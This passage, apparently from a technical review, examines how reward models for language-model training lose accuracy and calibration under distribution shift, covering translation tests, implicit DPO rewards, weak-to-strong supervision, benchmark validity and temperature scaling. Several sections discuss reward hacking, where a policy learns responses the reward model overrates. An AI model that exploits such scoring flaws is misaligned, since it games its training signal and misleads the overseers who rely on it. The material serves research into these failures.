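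The test treats annotators' choices as correct, so the estimated bonus will be zero if annotators and reward models equally overrate well-formatted but wrong answers.

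## Accuracy on responses from a different model or a later policy

Ackermann and colleagues point out that the policy moves further from the starting model throughout training. The obvious way to test how this affects a reward model is to compare its accuracy on the starting model's responses with its accuracy on a later policy's responses.

A drop measured this way may occur because the reward model judges the new text less accurately or because the new pairs are harder, and few experiments control for the difficulty of the pairs. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and the better response in every pair has a true reward 2 points higher. People then choose it 88% of the time, so even a perfect reward model agrees with only 88% of their labels. If a later policy writes more uniform responses and the gap shrinks to 1 point, this ceiling falls to 73%, and a perfect reward model would seem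 to have lost 15 percentage points of accuracy.

### Translated summaries and random words

LeVine and colleagues took an existing reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and tested it on Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, which resemble the model's training data. They then machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, kept the pairs and labels the same, and averaged the results over the three languages.

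Accuracy was 72.3% on the English originals, 70.3% with translated posts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated. Guessing gives 50%, so translating only the summaries removed 30% of the reward model's margin over chance, while translating only the posts removed 9%. Translating both made accuracy slightly worse than translating only the summaries, so the mismatch between an English post and a French summary doesn't explain the larger loss.

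Translation gives only one size of shift, so the researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability of a change step by step. They repeated each test with ten sets of random changes. Accuracy fell as the probability rose, and it fell more when the changes were in the summaries than in the posts. Translation had about the same effect as a 15% chance of changing each word, or about six changes in a 40-word summary. LeVine and colleagues suspect translation's effect was this mild because the underlying language model had seen many languages in pretraining. The reward model's confidence followed a different pattern from its accuracy.

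Both methods approximate policy drift poorly. They alter both responses in a pair in the same way, regardless of the reward model's scores, so they measure only the effect of unfamiliar text. Policy training also selects for responses that the reward model overrates. In addition, a trained policy usually keeps writing fluent text in the same language, which may be more familiar to the reward model than a machine translation. With a real policy, the loss could therefore be larger or smaller than 6.6 points.

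Another problem with random words is that once they make up most of two summaries, neither summary is better, and the original label means little. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that random words represent any real-world shift. Machine translation could also make the labels less reliable, for instance by garbling a name in the better summary.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

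Even completely random posts lowered the reward model's accuracy less than the researchers expected. This could mean that the reward model stays accurate on strange prompts, or that it hardly uses the prompt at all. A reward model can detect vague or clumsy writing without the original post, so it can order many pairs correctly from the summaries alone.

*DARM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure context neglect and traces it to training data in which the quality of a response depends only weakly on the prompt. If the better answer in most training pairs is also the better written one, training gives the reward model little signal about whether an answer fits the question. The model might then give a polished guide to Lisbon the same score whether the user asked about Lisbon or Porto.

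Their remedy adds a term to the training objective that encourages high conditional mutual information between the prompt $X$ and the score $R$, given the response $Y$:

$$I(X;R\mid Y)=H(R\mid Y)-H(R\mid X,Y).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The term is zero if the response alone determines the score, because the prompt then adds no information, and positive if the same response scores differently under different prompts. It is positive even when the score moves in the wrong direction, so the model still has to learn the right direction from the ordinary preference loss. Liu and colleagues report that their reward models were more accurate than strong baselines on both familiar and shifted data and led to better policies.

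Context neglect matters for policy training because a policy could exploit it by learning a single style of answer that scores well on every prompt. A prompt-shift test would not reveal this weakness and could even make the reward model look robust, since a score that doesn't depend on the prompt can't change when the prompt does.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Although direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, the policy it trains can serve as one. Its implicit reward is

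$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

so a response scores highly if DPO has made it more probable than it was under the starting model. With $\beta=0.03$, a response that has become 20 times as probable scores 0.09. Researchers call the kind of reward model described so far explicit. Developers sometimes use the implicit reward to label new pairs, which saves them from training a second model.

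Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two types in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. Starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, they trained both types on each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, in which several language models wrote the responses and GPT-4 labelled them; votes from Chatbot Arena; and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between assistant replies. They then tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

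On familiar data, accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set was 76.6% for the explicit models and 76.7% for the implicit ones. On the other datasets, it fell to 66.3% for the explicit models and 63.5% for the implicit ones. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. Lin and colleagues report that under shift, the implicit models were less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

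A developer who tested only on held-out pairs would have had no reason to prefer either type. But both types lost far more than the 3 points of accuracy that separated them. Some of this loss must come from differences between the datasets. Models trained and tested on HH-RLHF itself reached only 71% to 75%, so low accuracy there doesn't necessarily indicate a harmful shift.

These tests changed prompts, responses and labellers together. To isolate response shift, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts and generated new responses with two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the standard instruction-tuned model and one that had gone through several rounds of DPO. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure. The 2-billion-parameter explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one of the same size on both sets of responses.

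This is close to the situation in policy training, since one of the two sources was a policy after preference optimisation. But its developers had not optimised it against the tested reward models, so it had no particular tendency to exploit their errors. GPT-4 was also the only judge. The experiment is good evidence about which type of reward model handles new responses better, but weaker evidence about how much accuracy either type would lose on a policy trained against it.

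Lin and colleagues then used both types to train a policy. In each round, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote eight responses to every prompt. They paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest, and trained the policy on these preference pairs with DPO. They then measured the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

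| Stage | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| After DPO on the original pairs | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| After one round of new pairs | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| After two rounds | 13.9% | 11.1% |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 percentage points with the explicit reward model and 1.0 with the implicit one. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The prompts in these rounds also differed from those in UltraFeedback, so the result reflects shifts in both prompts and responses.

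### Why implicit rewards depend on exact wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, asked why two models with the same training data, loss and underlying network generalise so differently. They concluded that the implicit reward depends more on the exact words of a response.

Suppose a preferred response begins with "Yes". DPO raises the probability of "Yes" in that position. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so other tokens must become less likely, and "Absolutely" may be one of them. An answer with the same meaning can therefore lose reward because it uses a different word.

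An explicit reward model doesn't have this problem to the same degree. Let $h(x,y)$ be the language model's internal state after reading prompt $x$ and response $y$. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by

$$\Delta r(x',y')=\eta\,(1-P)\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\ h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big\rangle,$$

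where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $P$ is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labelled order. The score rises if the internal state for $y'$ resembles that of the preferred response more than that of the rejected one. Since internal states largely reflect meaning, a paraphrase tends to gain along with the original. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal states, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens absent from its training data, while an explicit one can order them correctly.

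One experiment tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. It used four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and agreement was always labelled as better. Explicit and implicit reward models both reached 100% accuracy on these responses. On paraphrases, the explicit models still reached 100%, but the implicit ones reached about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had led the implicit models to prefer reworded disagreement to reworded agreement.

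The effect was smaller on realistic data. The team fine-tuned six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters into explicit and implicit reward models using UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.5% for the explicit models and from 64.6% to 60.2% for the implicit ones. The explicit models' drop of 8.7 points is close to the 6.6 points that LeVine and colleagues measured with translated summaries, so newer language models haven't removed this sensitivity.

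The order reversed on mathematics and code, where the implicit models scored 72.0% and the explicit ones 62.1%. This advantage is unreliable. Among Lin and colleagues' smallest models, the implicit version scored higher on reasoning problems when trained on Chatbot Arena data (73.6% to 62.0%) but lower when trained on UltraFeedback (71.7% to 83.0%).

Razin and colleagues also reject a popular alternative explanation, that implicit reward models struggle because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward model was 99.3% accurate and the explicit one 98.0%, even though the implicit model could not produce a single correct route. To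 tell good responses from bad ones, it only has to make the good ones somewhat more probable than they were before training, even if they remain extremely rare.

### From short, weak answers to long, good ones

Policy training usually makes responses longer and, at least at first, better. *Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) includes both changes in GENIES, a set of 15 difficult shifts for reward models. Each shift pairs a training dataset with a different test dataset, so prompts and responses can change together. Other shifts go from easy to hard programming problems and from general questions to a test of sycophancy.

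The benchmark measures generalisation by differential elicitation, where higher is better. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.00 on the shift from short to long responses and 0.09 on the shift from low-quality to high-quality ones. A random baseline scored 0.52 and 0.38. Fine-tuning on short or low-quality responses therefore taught the reward model something that made it perform worse on long or high-quality ones.

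The random baseline did worse than LoRA on eight other shifts, so it can't replace training. Clymer and colleagues also tried several methods that derive a judgement from the model's internal states. One of these reached 0.63 on the length shift, but no method consistently beat the others across the benchmark. These results suggest that a reward model's accuracy could fall just because the policy writes longer answers, before it has found any unusual exploit.

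### How much of the drop comes from the shift

To separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new test, researchers can train another reward model on the new data and use it as a reference. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, did this with six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For a source dataset $S$ and a target dataset $T$, they measured

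$$G_{S\to T}=A(\text{trained on }T,\ \text{tested on }T)-A(\text{trained on }S,\ \text{tested on }T),$$

where $A$ is accuracy. Both reward models in this comparison face the same test pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a drop of 18.4 percentage points. The same language model trained on the Anthropic data scored 72.6% there, so 11.7 points of the drop are due to the shift and the other 6.7 to a harder test. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in the Anthropic data, so length may account for some of the shift. The prompts and annotation rules also differ.

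Over all pairs of datasets within the same category, the average loss in accuracy was 5.2 points, but for some pairs accuracy rose. A Llama reward model trained on one harmlessness dataset, RAIL, scored 96.5% on another, PKU-SafeRLHF, while the version trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%. Training on a different dataset can therefore improve accuracy, perhaps because the model learns a cleaner rule from one set of labels than from the other.

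The study's main subject was weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model labels the training pairs for a larger one. Researchers use this arrangement to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues trained teachers with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on true labels, then had them label new pairs for students with 8 billion parameters. When the students were trained on one dataset and tested on another, they scored 6.4 points lower than a large model trained on the target dataset's true labels. Training the students on the source dataset's true labels would still have left a gap of 5.2 points, so the teachers' mistakes accounted for only 1.2 points.

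Better labels on the old text would therefore have helped much less than labels on the new text. In one case, a large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels scored 58.4% on the Anthropic data, slightly below the 59.4% scored by a much smaller Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3.

Le and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, penalises the average squared difference, over the tokens of a response, between the student's internal states and those of a frozen copy of the original language model. This is meant to preserve broadly useful features that training on one dataset might distort. ANCHOR lowered the average shortfall from 6.4 to 5.5 points and lengthened training by about 14% in a typical run. It nearly eliminated the shortfall caused by the teachers' mistakes, but the shortfall caused by the shift remained.

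In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that strong models given plain weak-to-strong training often became worse than their weak supervisors under shift. They proposed learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors. In Le and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, plainly trained students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests under shift. Jeon and colleagues also studied image and text classification, so how severe the problem is probably depends on the task.

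A loss in pairwise accuracy can become larger when the reward model has to pick the best of several responses. Le and colleagues tested Llama students on sets of four responses to UltraFeedback prompts. A student plainly trained on UltraFeedback ordered 76.4% of pairs correctly and picked the best response 53.6% of the time. For one trained on HelpSteer3, the figures were 69.6% and 45.2%. The shift therefore lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on pairs and by 8.4 points on best-of-4 selection, which is closer to how developers use a reward model.

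### Benchmark scores and the policies they predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. RewardBench, released in 2024, tests accuracy on chat, safety and reasoning with 2,985 prompts and two responses to each. A benchmark score can predict the quality of a trained policy only if the reward model's errors on the benchmark resemble its errors on the policy's text.

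*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared RewardBench scores with the results of actual training. Among the top reward models, it found a negative correlation between the score and the quality of the resulting policy, so a higher score was no longer a reason to choose one of them over another. The paper's replacement benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses, with more diverse human preferences. Because it has about six responses per prompt, it can also test whether a reward model finds the best of several answers. The paper checked the new benchmark's measures against the results of RLHF, which had not been done for RewardBench when it was made.

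*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder successor to RewardBench by using reward models for best-of-n sampling and for training policies with PPO. Four of the reward models came from the same Tulu family as the policy and used familiar prompts.

| RewardBench 2 score | Policy trained with PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
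| 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |

The benchmark scores span 8.7 points, but the PPO results differ by less than 1. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score was nearly the best for best-of-n. Within this range, choosing a reward model with a higher benchmark score would have made almost no difference.

Some reward models did well on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-n sampling but lagged behind in PPO. These models came from a different family than the policy or had trained on unfamiliar prompts. One likely reason they lagged is that PPO can move the policy much further from the starting model than best-of-n can. A developer who tests a reward model only with best-of-n could miss a problem that appears during reinforcement learning. The comparison groups different families with unfamiliar prompts, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Using a reward model from the policy's own family is still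 an easy precaution.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Part of the reason accuracy predicts so little is that it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which errors affect a policy during training. In the simplest version of their model, training raises or lowers the logit of a response $y$ (the number that the softmax converts into a probability) at the rate

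$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's average score. A response gains ground if it scores above average, and common responses gain ground faster than rare ones.

Suppose the policy gives the best response with probability 0.1%, a mediocre one with probability 10%, and bad ones the rest of the time. Their true qualities are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is about −0.82. With perfectly accurate scores, the upward push on a response is its probability times the amount by which its quality exceeds the average. This is $0.001\times1.82\approx0.0018$ for the best response and $0.1\times1.62\approx0.16$ for the mediocre one. The mediocre response gets about 90 times the push, and the policy can settle on it for a very long time.

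Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The average reward falls to about −1, so training barely changes the probability of the mediocre response, and only the best response still becomes more likely. The error makes the reward model less accurate but helps the policy. Shang and colleagues prove that the training time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough.

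Reward model errors can be harmless. If a bad response scores below the policy's average, how far below makes little difference. The most clearly harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which leads to reward hacking. Scoring a bad response as mediocre can also do harm, because the policy may stall at producing such responses.

The theory also treats errors on very rare responses as harmless, but this guarantee weakens exponentially with training time. With scores between −1 and 1 and feature vectors of length 1, it keeps the policy within 1% of the one that true rewards would produce only if the misjudged responses have a total probability below about one in 2 million for one unit of training time, or about one in 50 billion for two. The earlier example doesn't contradict the theory, because a flaw in 0.1% of responses is far too common for the guarantee to apply.

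The errors that matter also change as the policy improves. A response that scores 0.5 gains probability while the policy's average score is 0, but loses probability once the average reaches 0.8. Errors among the highest-scoring responses therefore become more important during training, and an accuracy test on the starting model's typical responses becomes less relevant.

Shang and colleagues turned this idea into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrongly ordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. For example, if the better response scores −2, the worse one −1 and the policy averages 0, the pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

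The researchers trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every measure and was sometimes negative. Even at 0.4, the ranking by accuracy would account for only 16% of the variation in the ranking by improvement. They found similar trends when a GPT model replaced ArmoRM as the judge.

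The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model, but the researchers also saw the predicted stalling in a real language model. They asked a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two formatting rules and gave it half a point for each. When one rule was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both rules could then work better, although in other cases half points worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

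The size of the gaps between scores also matters, and accuracy ignores it. Earlier work that Shang and colleagues build on found that if a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, training becomes very slow, even if it ranks them perfectly. So even accuracy measured on the policy's own text would miss part of what makes a reward model useful for training.

### Accuracy before and after each shift

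The table lists the main accuracy results. For Le and colleagues, "before" is the accuracy of a reward model trained on the target dataset, so that differences in difficulty between tests don't affect the comparison.

| Study and reward model | Shift and design | Before | After | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues, one DeBERTa model | Prompts machine-translated, same labels | 72.3% | 70.3% | Strange prompts cost this model little, possibly because it makes little use of them |
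| LeVine and colleagues, same model | Responses machine-translated, same labels | 72.3% | 65.7% | Unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy even without optimisation against the score |
| LeVine and colleagues, same model | Both machine-translated, same labels | 72.3% | 64.4% | The mismatch in language doesn't explain the loss on translated responses |
| Lin and colleagues, explicit models | Five other datasets, new prompts, responses and labellers | 76.6% | 66.3% | Accuracy varies widely between datasets, partly because some are harder |
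| Lin and colleagues, implicit models | Same five datasets | 76.7% | 63.5% | Equal accuracy on familiar text can hide a difference in robustness |
| Razin and colleagues, explicit models | Responses paraphrased or translated | 75.2% | 66.5% | Newer language models are still sensitive to wording |
| Razin and colleagues, implicit models | Responses paraphrased or translated | 64.6% | 60.2% | Explicit models keep their lead when only the wording changes |
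| Le and colleagues, Llama model with true labels | Trained on HelpSteer3, tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data | 72.6% | 61.0% | The wrong training data can cost over 11 points on the same test |

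## Whether the reward model's confidence can be trusted after a shift

Falling accuracy would do less damage if the reward model's confidence fell with it. Developers could then discount doubtful scores or send the pairs behind them to human judges. The Bradley–Terry formula supplies a confidence for every pair, namely the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response:

$$c=\sigma(|\Delta|),$$

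where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two scores.

### Expected calibration error

A reward model is well calibrated if it orders 80% of pairs correctly when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. A single pair can't reveal this, because the reward model is simply right or wrong about it. LeVine and colleagues therefore use expected calibration error (ECE), the standard measure. They sort $N$ pairs into ten groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

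$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in group $m$. The invented figures below, with four groups for simplicity, describe 1,000 pairs from a starting model and 1,000 from a later policy.

| Average confidence | Pairs | Accuracy, starting model | Accuracy, later policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 300 | 54% | 52% |
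| 70% | 300 | 71% | 60% |
| 85% | 200 | 83% | 70% |
| 95% | 200 | 94% | 80% |

For the starting model, the gaps are 1, 1, 2 and 1 percentage points, so the ECE is $0.3\times1+0.3\times1+0.2\times2+0.2\times1=1.2\%$. For the later policy, the gaps are 3, 10, 15 and 15 points, and the ECE is 9.9%. Average confidence is 73.5% in both cases, so a developer who watched only the confidence would miss the fall in accuracy from 72.9% to 63.6%.

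A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. If the reward model gave every pair from the later policy a confidence of 63.6%, which is its accuracy on those pairs, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't show which judgements were more likely to be right. Researchers often also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For a confidence of 90%, the squared difference is 0.01 if the reward model is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A low Brier score requires confidence that is both calibrated and informative.

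### Pair confidence and the quality of a single response

Even when a reward model is well calibrated on pairs, its scores don't measure absolute quality. A 1-point gap between two responses gives 73% confidence that the higher-scoring one is preferred, whether both are excellent or both are useless, and the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs and treated $\sigma(r)$, the sigmoid of its score, as the probability that a response was correct. The model predicted 90% where the true rate was 47%.

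Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, describe a different kind of miscalibration. For each of 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they drew 100 responses from the starting model and plotted each response's score against its rank. If the reward model were perfectly calibrated in their sense, the points for every prompt would lie on the same straight line. For most prompts, the points deviated significantly from that line, by amounts that varied between prompts.

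This test uses no human labels, and its result can differ completely from ECE. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and all score within 0.1 points of one another. The reward model's confidence is then at most 52.5% for every pair, close to the correct 50%, yet the ranks still run from lowest to highest. The plot is good evidence that the same score means different things on different prompts, but it doesn't show whether the reward model's confidence in pairs is accurate.

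Balashankar and colleagues replace the score with the share of the starting model's responses that it beats. They call this the calibrated reward:

$$C(x,y)=P_{z\sim\pi_0}\big(r(x,y)>r(x,z)\big)+\tfrac12P_{z\sim\pi_0}\big(r(x,y)=r(x,z)\big).$$

With 100 samples per prompt, there is a 95% probability that the estimated share of responses a given response outscores is within 0.14 of the true share, for every response. On helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, a larger reward model judged that policies trained on this measure won more often at a given KL divergence than those trained with competing methods. But the measure repeats every mistake in the reward model's ordering, and it cannot rise above 1, the value it reaches when a response outscores all 100 samples. This cap removes the incentive to chase extreme scores, but it also means the measure can't distinguish among the best responses.

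### Why small shifts are the dangerous ones

Much of the work on calibration under shift builds on a benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They compared seven ways of obtaining confidence from neural networks on images, newsgroup posts and advertising clicks. They distorted two of the image datasets in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the distortion grew, and good calibration on clean data usually didn't carry over to distorted data. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best on most measures.

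Those networks are tiny by current standards, but in tests on language models, too, calibration on familiar data is a poor guide to calibration after a shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested how well calibration methods transfer between languages and between subjects. Its main method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8% under language shift, against 14% for the models' raw token probabilities. A variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities when transferred between mathematics datasets. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) is more encouraging. It fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on easy science questions and reports that its calibration method remained effective on three other question sets.

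The clearest figures for reward models come from LeVine and colleagues' translation experiment. Their model was already badly calibrated on the English originals, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 14.5%. Translating only the posts lowered the ECE to 10.8%, while translating only the summaries raised it to 20.0%. Translating both raised it to 19.8%.

If the reward model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Translating the summaries would then have lowered average confidence only from 86.8% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Translating the posts would have lowered confidence by 5.7 points and accuracy by only 2.0, so the better calibration there would have come from a general loss of confidence that happened to offset some of the original excess.

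In the random-word experiment, as LeVine and colleagues changed more words in the summaries, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became more overconfident. With much heavier changes, confidence dropped sharply, closing the gap with accuracy. The model was better calibrated on the most garbled summaries than on the originals.

A reward model with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing. Its low confidence is at least a sign that its scores are unreliable. After a small shift, that sign is missing because the scores still look decisive. Policy training produces small shifts first, and a policy that keeps writing fluent text may never shift far enough for the reward model's confidence to collapse. The evidence comes from one small reward model and artificial edits, so the exact range of shifts over which a current reward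 model would be unreliable but still look confident is unknown.

### Calibration at high scores

Policy training, unlike random edits, can raise the reward model's confidence while its accuracy falls. If a policy's response scores 4 points above one from the starting model, the reward model's confidence that people will prefer it is 98%, even if the extra points come entirely from a flaw that the reward model scores too highly.

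Bai and colleagues checked calibration on held-out comparisons by plotting accuracy against the score gap $\Delta$. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data closely followed the predicted curve $\sigma(\Delta)$. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This is a good result, but it covers only text similar to the training data and scores in the ordinary range.

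Above that range, Bai and colleagues say their reward models become progressively less calibrated, and they attribute this to a shortage of high-scoring training examples. Some of their evidence measures accuracy rather than calibration. Their final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from early models, 70% on comparisons between responses that an earlier reward model had selected, and 67% on comparisons from policies trained with reinforcement learning. A perfectly calibrated reward model could show the same decline, because better responses tend to have similar scores.

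A 1-point gain in the reward model's score predicts a gain of about 174 points on the Elo rating scale, which comes from chess. As training progressed, the Elo ratings from crowdworkers' choices did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attribute a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift.

The reward model also made confident errors on text from an unfamiliar source. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was right 86% of the time but confidently wrong about three pairs of answers. The worst error was on a question about how US presidential elections work. One writer admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other gives a detailed but wrong answer, putting the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538). The reward model scored the second answer much higher. People had written both answers, whereas the model's human-preference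 training data contained only model-written ones.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found a similar pattern in policies trained against a reward model. The reward model's preference scores at first tracked the policies' win rates, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened when scores rose above about 0.8. The paper proposes bounding the reward so that the policy gains little from raising scores past that level. DeepSeek-V3 may have its own biases, so the 0.8 threshold is specific to this setup.

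### Temperature scaling on old and new text

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every score gap by a constant $T$:

$$c_T=\sigma(|\Delta|/T).$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled pairs. If the reward model is 73% accurate on pairs with a gap of 2, where its raw confidence is 88%, then dividing the gap by $T=2$ lowers its confidence to 73%. This doesn't change the order of the responses, so accuracy stays the same.

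A temperature fitted on old text can fail on new text because the old labels can't be used to measure how often the reward model is right on the new text. If accuracy at a reward gap of 2 falls to 60%, the right temperature is $2/\log(0.6/0.4)\approx4.9$, but the old one still gives 73% confidence. If accuracy falls below 50%, no positive temperature works, because raising the temperature can only lower confidence toward 50%. A single temperature also can't fix a reward model that remains reliable on plain answers but has become unreliable on long, heavily formatted ones.

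Dividing the scores by $T$ before policy training has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the KL penalty coefficient by $T$. The policy doesn't move as far, but it still moves towards the same responses, including any that the reward model overrates.

Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling became much less useful as shifts grew. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a quarter of the distorted test sets had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 28.8% without temperature scaling, and a quarter had at least 18.0% with it. On advertising clicks, it raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that it had almost no effect on a current model for satellite images. Under simulated cloud, the ECE was 40.0% before temperature scaling and 40.3% after.

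Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, provide a larger test on language models acting as judges. Each judge gave a probability that an answer was correct. The researchers fitted a correction on one of eight tasks, such as mathematics, summarisation or coding, and applied it to another. Besides temperature scaling they tried Platt scaling, which has two parameters:

$$s'=\sigma\big(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s)+b\big),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(s)=\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

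The table gives averages for the main set of 448 transfers, with eight judges of 1 to 7 billion parameters each. A transfer counts as worse if the correction raised the Brier score.

| Correction | Labels from the new task | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 39.3% | – |
| Temperature from the old task | 0 | 28.1% | 13% |
| Platt scaling from the old task | 0 | 37.1% | 34% |
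| Temperature from the new task | 16 | 25.4% | 9% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | 16 | 25.7% | 12% |

Reusing the temperature fitted on the old task was therefore much better than no correction for these very overconfident judges. Platt scaling transferred badly, probably because its intercept $b$ reflects how often answers were correct on the old task. For four stronger judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw probabilities were better, reusing old Platt corrections made the probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. Using just 16 labels from the new task gave the best results.

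The ECE figures make the judges look worse calibrated than they were. Each test had only 24 answers, split into four groups of six, and with groups that small, chance alone can give a perfectly calibrated judge an ECE of up to about 16%. The judges also scored single answers, and nobody was optimising a policy against them.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled text can't guarantee calibration without further assumptions. Suppose all the new answers look alike to the judge, and that 25% of them are correct in one world and 75% in another. If the old labels and the new text are identical in the two worlds, any correction must output the same probability in both, and that probability will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

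With preference data, the annotators can change as well as the text. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews cover shifts in the inputs but not in the distribution of human labels. If one group of annotators prefers a response 80% of the time and another group only 60%, a temperature fitted to the first group makes the reward model overconfident about the second, even on identical text.

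### Estimating accuracy without labels

If the reward model's confidence stayed calibrated, a developer could measure its accuracy on a new policy's responses without labels, by averaging the confidence. In the invented example above, this average is 73.5% for the later policy, almost 10 points higher than the actual accuracy.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't require calibrated confidence, called average thresholded confidence. For a reward model, the developer would first find a threshold $t$ such that the share of old pairs with confidence above $t$ equals the accuracy on those pairs:

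$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[c_i^{\text{old}}>t\big]=\text{accuracy}_{\text{old}}.$$

The estimated accuracy on new text is then the share of new pairs with confidence above the same threshold $t$. If the reward model was 73% accurate on old pairs and 64% of new pairs exceed the threshold, the estimate is 64%. Temperature scaling doesn't change the estimate, because it changes the confidence and the threshold together.

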